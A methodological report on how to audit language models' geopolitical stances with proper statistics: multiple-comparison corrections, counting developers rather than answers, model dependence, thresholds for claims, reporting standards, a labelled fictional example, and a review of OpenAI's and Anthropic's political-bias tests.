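A ranking of 11 models contains 55 pairs. If all 11 had the same true stance, testing every pair at the 5% level would produce nearly three false differences on average. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each pair needs a p-value below 0.0009. Detecting a gap of 0.3 then takes 177 questions instead of 81. *Holm's method* gives the same protection and detects at least as many differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/55, the next with 0.05/54 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. An auditor who only wants to compare ten models with one reference model can specify this in advance and correct for ten tests.

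Apparent differences between models are often not significant after such corrections. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for comparing models, reanalysed a public comparison and found that a third of the gaps between adjacently ranked models were not significant after correction.

Ranks are especially unstable when models have similar stances. With 60 questions and a correlation of 0.6, two models whose true stances differ by 0.1 will be ranked in the wrong order about one time in five. The auditor can therefore give each model a range of ranks. If two of the 11 models score significantly higher than a given model and three score significantly lower, its rank is between third and eighth.

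Readers often check whether two models' confidence intervals overlap, which is a poor test for paired data. With 81 questions, each model's interval is about ±0.23, so the intervals overlap unless the scores differ by at least 0.47. But if the two models' scores on each question have a correlation of 0.6, the interval for the difference is ±0.21, and a gap of 0.3 is clearly significant. Intervals that don't overlap do indicate a difference, but overlapping intervals don't show whether there is one. Wang adds that a single error bar per model can't work for every pair, because the difference between two similar models may have little noise while the difference between either of them and a third model has a lot. Auditors should publish the paired differences with their own intervals.

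### From one model to a country's developers

In 2025, NIST reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as US reference models did. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quotes a reaction saying the evaluation confirms long-standing warnings about "PRC models". But the evaluation compared only one Chinese developer, DeepSeek, with two American ones, OpenAI and Anthropic, so it can't show how Moonshot's or Alibaba's models behave.

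For a claim about a country's developers, each developer counts once, just as each question counts once in a claim about an issue range. The error variance of the gap between two countries includes this term:

**developer variance × (1/developers in one country + 1/developers in the other)**

Asking more questions doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from differences between developers in the same country. Suppose the true stances of developers within a country have a standard deviation of 0.6. With four Chinese and three American developers, the interval for the gap between the countries is ±1.18 even after unlimited questions. With ten of each, it is ±0.56. This uncertainty disappears only if the claim is about the tested developers themselves, for example because they are all the major ones in their countries.

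Recent audits have far more data than developers:

- Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, collected 1.9 billion data points from 16 models. The models belong to four families, one each from the United States, China, Canada and France, so the audit can't separate the effect of a country from that of a company.
- Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, gave two surveys of moral values to ten Chinese and ten American models. The American ones come from only four companies.
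- Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures and then rate how favourable each description was. The models come from 17 organisations, the broadest range of the three, but the most distinctive region, the Arab countries, is represented by two.

Haslett and colleagues compared every survey participant with every model and treated the tens of thousands of resulting pairs as separate observations. On one survey, models were more similar to people from their developer's country by 0.008 on a similarity scale from -1 to 1, with a p-value of 5 × 10⁻¹³. That p-value would be appropriate only if the study had tested thousands of developers. Their main finding, that every model answered more like Americans than like Chinese people, is much more reliable, because a unanimous result from even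 ten independent developers would have a p-value of 0.002.

Buyl and colleagues also found large differences between developers in the same country. Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok were at opposite ends of the range for American models, and Alibaba's model was more internationally oriented than Baidu's. These differences are the developer variance in the formula, which an audit with one developer per country can't measure.

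### What six out of seven shows

In Bladon and Bent's audit, post-training moved six of seven developers' models towards the developer's own side. A sign test gives p = 0.125, the same as for six questions out of seven. Adding a thousand scenarios would make the estimate of each shift more precise, but the sample would still be seven developers.

The researchers also ran a t-test, which accounts for the size of the shifts, and got p = 0.032. The mean shift towards the home side was +1.16 in log-odds. The evidence looks stronger on this test because the only shift in the opposite direction, Yi's -0.25, was also the smallest, while the largest, Qwen's +3.06, was in the expected direction.

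Both tests assume that the seven developers are independent. The t-test also assumes that the shifts are roughly bell-shaped and that a point of log-odds means the same in every model. A *signed-rank test*, which uses only the direction of each shift and the rank order of their sizes, gives p = 0.031, so the result holds without the bell-shape assumption. But it depends on including GLM, whose base model the researchers consider atypical. Without GLM, the signed-rank p rises to 0.063. The evidence for a home-country effect is therefore suggestive. An auditor should choose the test before seeing which one gives the smaller p.

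Counting home-side shifts has another problem, because for the three Western models a home-side shift means a shift against China, not one in favour of the United States or France. If post-training pushed every model against China, those three would automatically count as home-side shifts. Comparing the four Chinese shifts with the three Western ones avoids this problem. Every Chinese shift is higher than every Western one, which is the clearest result possible. But seven developers can be divided into groups of four and three in only 35 ways, so the two-sided p-value can't be lower than 2/35, or 0.057.

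Adding three more developers can make a large difference. Guey and colleagues tested 11 models from ten developers, five of them Chinese. Two of the models are OpenAI's, so their scores are averaged. Every Chinese developer had a less pro-American score than every other developer. The closest two were Zhipu at -0.35 and Google at -0.29. Only 2 of the 252 ways to split ten developers into two groups of five would separate the scores this completely, so p is 0.008. The gap between the two groups' averages is 0.82, with an interval from 0.40 to 1.24. The interval accounts for the choice of developers but not for the choice of the seven topics.

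Not every model sides with its developer's government, and testing a few developers can be enough to show this. Alibaba's Qwen was one of the models that leaned against China in Choi and colleagues' tests. In *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) had four models vote on 5,555 UN General Assembly resolutions. GPT-5 supported 96% of the 2,104 resolutions that the United States opposed and both China and Russia supported, while DeepSeek supported only 36%. Part of this gap may reflect a general tendency to approve or reject resolutions, since GPT-5 supported 97% of the full set and DeepSeek 38%, and the test had no reversed versions.

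### When models are not independent cases

Versions of the same model are the clearest example of models that are not independent. Elbouanani and colleagues found that the main patterns in Qwen 2.5 persisted in Qwen 3, so counting both as separate Chinese models would mostly count Alibaba twice. The auditor should first average the results from each developer's models, or choose one model per developer in advance.

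Models from different companies can also be related. Vikhr, a Russian developer in Buyl and colleagues' study, built its model on one from Mistral. Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers, can also link models. If two Chinese developers used answers from the same American model, their models might share a lean that has nothing to do with China.

Developers rarely disclose enough to trace such links, but similar mistakes can be a sign of them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% expected by chance. Models agreed more on wrong answers when they shared a company or an architecture, and also when they were more accurate, even if they came from different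 companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer in 99.9% of such cases, although Kim and colleagues know of no public link between them.

Other studies found similarly close agreement. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.6 between different models' errors in rough numerical estimates, but no clear sign that models of the same family were more alike. That study covered only 15 models, so it could easily have missed the family effect that Kim and colleagues detected.

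None of these figures measures how far developers' overall stances depend on each other. Similar answers to individual questions make a paired comparison more precise, because they raise the correlation in its formula. A lean that all models share, perhaps from the same English web text, also cancels when an auditor compares models from two countries. Dependence between developers in the same country is the harmful kind. If the stances of five Chinese developers had a correlation of 0.25 for reasons unrelated to China, the formula used for related questions would count them as only 2.5 independent developers.

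Some of the causes that make models similar are part of what the auditor wants to measure. Haslett and colleagues note that the Chinese government requires models to embed socialist values. If that rule makes Chinese models alike, the similarity is an effect of the country and not a reason to discount them. An auditor usually can't tell whether similarity comes from such a rule or from distillation, so a practical check is to list each model's developer and any known parent model, then repeat the comparison, leaving out one related group at a time.

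## Stating what a small question set shows

An audit should conclude no more than its questions support, however many answers the model gave. This report proposes the thresholds below, which are not an established standard. They assume the variances used earlier: 0.81 for questions, 0.25 for wordings and 0.09 for runs.

| Independent questions | What the auditor can claim | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 6 | the answers, listed one by one | even five matching answers have a p-value of 0.0625 |
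| 6 to about 20 | a direction, if it is consistent and survives reversal | six matching answers have a p-value of 0.031, but the average is only known to within ±1.13 with six questions and ±0.50 with 20 |
| About 20 to 60 | a direction, with a provisional average and its interval | the interval narrows from ±0.50 to ±0.28 |
| About 60 or more | an average with its interval | the audit has an 80% chance of detecting a lean of 0.39 |
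| The same count for each topic or country pair | a profile | each part of a profile is a separate claim |

A direction is consistent if it passes the sign test, which allows no exceptions among six questions, one among nine and five among 20. It survives reversal if the average stays on the same side of zero whether the auditor counts only the pro-American statements or only the pro-Chinese ones. In Guey and colleagues' 2026 audit, all four models with a lean distinguishable from zero pass the reversal test. GPT-4o-mini fails it because its two averages fall on opposite sides of zero. A strong habit of agreeing can hide a small lean, so failing the test leaves a model's direction unresolved and doesn't show that the model is neutral.

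Six questions can detect little except a strong lean. If a model's true average is +0.4, its answer to a single question favours the United States about 65% of the time, so all six answers do only 7% of the time. If the true average is +1.5, all six do about 60% of the time.

The choice of sixty questions is a judgement about how much precision is useful. An interval of ±0.28 is about a quarter of the distance between a neutral answer and "agree", which is narrow enough to distinguish a slight lean from a clear one. The choice also assumes that the questions are spread across many instructions, because using a single instruction can widen the interval to ±0.48.

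A profile covering several topics needs more questions per topic than a test of one topic alone, because the significance threshold for each topic has to be stricter. With six topics, the Bonferroni correction lowers it from 0.05 to 0.0083. Meeting that threshold takes at least eight questions per topic, all answered in the same direction (p = 0.0078), so a profile of which way the model leans on each topic needs at least 48 questions. A profile of its average stance on each topic, with an interval of ±0.28 around each average, needs 360.

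### When the thresholds move

The threshold of six comes from counting sides, so it doesn't depend on the variances. The thresholds of 20 and 60 do, and the auditor should recalculate them from the pilot:

| Total variance in the pilot | Questions needed for ±0.28 |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 15 |
| 1.15 | 60 |
| 2.5 | 125 |

The first row describes a model that gives similar, mild answers on every issue, with most scores within half a point of its average. For this model, 15 questions give as precise an average as 60 do in the running example. The last row describes a model that strongly supports the United States on some issues and China on others. Measuring its average that precisely takes about 125 questions, and even then the average will be a poor guide to any one answer.

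### Leaving out one question at a time

Leaving out a question, to see whether the result depends on it, changes the average by:

**change = (average - question's score) / (number of questions - 1)**

In the running example, the average stays positive whichever question the auditor leaves out, ranging from +0.05 to +0.75. That range is not a confidence interval and doesn't prove a lean towards the United States. To get the standard error, the auditor squares the five changes in the average, adds them up, multiplies by 4/5 and takes the square root. The result is 0.45, the same as before, so the confidence interval still includes zero.

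In a large set, no single question can change the average much. With 60 questions and an average of +0.4, removing even a score of -2 raises the average by only 0.04. Eight related questions can move the average together, so the auditor should also leave out each topic in turn.

The same check works for model judges. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing repeated his analysis of safety ratings, leaving out one of the three judges each time. Differences involving the judges made up 73% of the variance with all three included and between 68% and 83% with any one removed, so no single judge was responsible for the large share.

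### What to report

Readers can check a conclusion only if the auditor publishes:

- the issue range, how the auditor chose questions from it, and any questions they dropped
- every wording, instruction and set of answer options, including discarded ones
- the languages, and how the auditor checked the translations
- the exact model version, the dates and country of the requests, and all settings, including any system prompt
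- the number of runs of each prompt
- refusals, by topic and language
- the scoring rules, the coders or model judges, and how well the judges agree with people
- the variance among questions, wordings, instructions and runs
- the score for each question, and the average with each question and each topic left out

Discarding a prompt wording can change the result. One of Messing's five prompts for a knowledge test left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies were cut off before the model had answered. He excluded that prompt and reported the exclusion. Keeping it and counting the cut-off replies as wrong would have raised the share of the variance due to prompts from about 3% to 70%.

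Trying several instructions and publishing only one can shift the result by more than the margin of error. If instructions move the average with a standard deviation of 0.2, the most pro-American of ten instructions will score about 0.31 above their mean, compared with a margin of ±0.28 for 60 questions. Publishing all ten averages removes the temptation to pick a favorable one.

A midterm election test shows why reports should give the settings and instruction alongside the headline result. According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), a second-hand account of a TechCrunch story, the design studio Convovo asked two models about nearly 500 US races through the developer interface and told them to name one candidate without hedging. OpenAI's model picked the Democrat in 97% of its answers, and Grok picked the Republican in 92%. OpenAI objected that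 the test doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) provides evidence for that objection. In the study, 160 Americans put election questions to their own ChatGPT accounts, and two model judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. Both results can be correct, because Convovo's 500 races share one instruction and support a precise claim only about forced picks, not ordinary advice. The Algorithms+Elections Project also found that turning on ChatGPT's memory moved answers towards the user's party by about 0.1 standard deviations. The shift is small, but an auditor can't rule it out without recording the memory setting.

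Published guidance recommends reporting much of the same information. Camuffo and colleagues want researchers to report how labels vary across prompts, models and repeated samples. They also advise against using language models to label concepts whose validity is disputed, where experts' disagreement is meaningful and not just noise. Geopolitical stance is probably such a concept, so a model should not be the only judge of where an answer falls on the scale.

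Messing criticises tests whose confidence intervals reflect only repeated runs of the same tasks, and advises readers to treat such intervals as lower bounds on the uncertainty. He quotes the GPT-5 system card, where OpenAI warns that its method "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals". On one public ranking of coding agents, the published intervals separated four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models, but none of them stayed separate after he allowed for the choice of tasks and of the software that runs the model.

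### A complete fictional report

Suppose an auditor tests an imaginary chatbot with 48 questions, eight on each of six topics. Each question has four wordings, each wording has a reversed version, and the model answers everything five times in English and five times in Chinese. That makes 48 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 5 = 3,840 answers. The averages are:

| Topic | English | Chinese | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
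| Taiwan | +1.1 | +0.4 | 0.7 |
| Maritime disputes | +0.7 | +0.2 | 0.5 |
| Technology controls | +0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| International bodies | +0.3 | -0.2 | 0.5 |
| Trade | +0.1 | -0.3 | 0.4 |
| Dollar and sanctions | -0.3 | -0.7 | 0.4 |
| Mean | +0.40 | -0.10 | 0.50 |

The auditor publishes these details with them:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Issue range | US-China disputes in the news of both countries over the past two years, in six equally weighted topics |
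| Selection | eight disputes per topic, drawn at random from a published list; none dropped |
| Wordings | four per question, with reversals; 16 instructions, spread evenly over the topics; both answer orders used equally often; full text in an appendix |
| Languages | English and simplified Chinese; a second translation moved the Chinese average by 0.05 |
| Model and dates | exact version name; 9 to 22 November 2026, from Germany |
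| Settings | product defaults; temperature not disclosed; memory and web search off; no stated asker |
| Runs | five per prompt, each in a new conversation |
| Refusals | 80, all in Chinese and about Taiwan |
| Scoring | agreement ratings from -2 to +2, with no judge |
| Variances | 0.61 among questions within a topic, 0.25 among wordings, 0.09 among runs, 0.04 among instructions |
| Reversal, in English | +0.7 on pro-American statements, +0.1 on pro-Chinese ones |
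| Left out, in English | +0.37 to +0.44 without one question; +0.26 to +0.54 without one topic |

In each language, a question has eight statements and 40 answers. The six topics are the whole issue range, so differences between them add no error, and the error variance of each language's average is:

**(0.61 + 0.25/8 + 0.09/40)/48 + 0.04/16 = 0.016**

The standard error is 0.126 and the interval is ±0.25. The auditor calculates the interval for the language gap from the 48 differences between languages, which have a standard deviation of 0.4 within topics. The topic profile was planned in advance for English only, and its intervals are ±0.80 after correcting for six topics.

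These results support the statements on the left, but not those on the right:

| Supported | Overstated |
|---|---|
| When it rates statements in English, the model leans towards the United States on average across the six topics (+0.40, interval +0.15 to +0.65). Much of this lean comes from Taiwan. | 3,840 tests prove that the model is pro-American. |
| In Chinese, the audit doesn't establish which country the model favours (-0.10, interval -0.35 to +0.15). | In Chinese, the model switches sides and supports Beijing. |
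| The same questions score 0.50 closer to China in Chinese than in English (interval 0.38 to 0.62). | The model tells Chinese users what their government wants to hear. |
| In English, Taiwan is the only topic with a clear direction (+1.1, interval +0.30 to +1.90). | The model favours the United States on security and China on finance. |

The first overstatement comes from counting each of the 1,920 English answers as a separate question, which would give an interval of only ±0.05. The qualification about Taiwan is also needed, because without that topic the average is +0.26 and its interval just includes zero (-0.02 to +0.54).

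The claim about finance is based on eight questions, which average -0.3 with an interval from -1.10 to +0.50. Even the maritime average of +0.7 has an interval that includes zero.

The write-up should report refusals separately. The model refused a quarter of the Chinese prompts about Taiwan. If all of those refusals were scored as -2, the Chinese average on Taiwan would be -0.20 and the overall Chinese average would also be -0.20. If they were all scored as +2, the averages would be +0.80 and -0.03. The overall result hardly changes, but the audit can't establish the model's stance on Taiwan in Chinese.

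### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclose

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) and Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describe how each company tests its own models for political bias. Both tests use open-ended answers and mostly concern US politics, so neither supports a claim about a model's stance on Taiwan or sanctions.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
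| Issues | 100 topics, from US party platforms and cultural debates | 150 topics, weighted equally |
| Prompts | about 500, one for each of five political slants per topic; ten printed | 1,350 pairs from opposing sides, in nine kinds of task; all available to download |
| Settings | models named; web search excluded | reasoning setting and system prompt given for each model |
| Grader | GPT-5 thinking; simplified instructions printed | Claude Sonnet 4.5; full instructions published; two other models as checks |
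| Runs per prompt | not stated | not stated |
| Confidence intervals | none stated | reported, with a warning that results may fluctuate beyond them |

Anthropic discloses much more, and other researchers can repeat its test. Neither post breaks down the variance or gives results with topics left out.

Both tests cover enough topics to estimate an average, but each has fewer topics than prompts. In Anthropic's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated 94% of the pairs even-handedly. If all 1,350 pairs were independent, the margin of error would be about ±1.3 percentage points. If the nine pairs on each topic always got the same verdict, it would be about ±3.8. Gemini's 97% is clearly higher under the first assumption but not the second. Anthropic sensibly describes the top four models, which scored from 94% to 97%, as similar.

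The graders are harder to assess. Claude and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of even-handedness verdicts, compared with 85% for people in a similar test. But if each grader passed about 90% of pairs, they would agree 82% of the time by chance. Their scores for whole models correlated at 0.86. If that figure comes from the six models in the main comparison, the true correlation could plausibly be from 0.16 to 0.98.

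Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* is more informative because it explains where the graders differed. They disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs that Claude failed, in which one reply was polite but never did what the user asked. Graders can therefore agree closely overall and still disagree about one model.

OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. It acknowledges that the figure is low partly because politically slanted questions are rare. If one response in 1,000 were about politics, 0.01% of all responses would equal 10% of the political ones. A geopolitical audit should report biased answers as a share of the answers about geopolitics.

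Later results show why version and settings matter. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 repeats the test with and without the system prompt. Without it, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% for even-handedness, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, mainly because it treated requests for humorous stories and persuasion more evenly. The card also notes that older models' scores differ from those in earlier cards because the evaluation has changed, so scores from different cards are not directly comparable.

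### Box-ticking and cost

Fixed thresholds encourage auditors to reach a number without improving the measurement. An auditor could reach 60 by writing ten nearly identical questions on each of six disputes. If scores within a dispute have a correlation of 0.5, those 60 count as only 11 independent questions. Meeting a threshold also doesn't show that the questions are fair or the format is realistic. Messing calls his method "a diagnostic tool rather than a mechanical rule", because its recommendations depend on which prompts and judges the pilot includes.

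This objection is right about how auditors should plan. Anyone with a pilot study should use its variances, and every average should come with an interval, as V-Dem's estimates do. The thresholds are most useful to an editor or official who has only a headline and a question count, and who can at least use them to avoid treating seven questions as a measurement of a model's stance on everything.

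A small team could run a similar audit with far fewer than 3,840 answers. If the fictional auditor had used one wording and one run of each statement, keeping the reversals and both languages, the audit would have needed 192 answers, and the interval for each language would have been ±0.28 instead of ±0.25. The other 3,648 answers mainly help to estimate the variances and make the scores for single questions more precise, and a team could get most of that from a pilot on a few questions.

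Writing 48 distinct questions, checking that the reversals are true opposites and having people verify the translations take far more effort than collecting answers. Teams can share that work by publishing their question sets, as Anthropic did. A team that can write only a dozen good questions can still publish a useful result. It can report the 12 scores, and it can also report the direction of the model's stance if at least ten scores fall on the same side and the direction holds when the questions are reversed.
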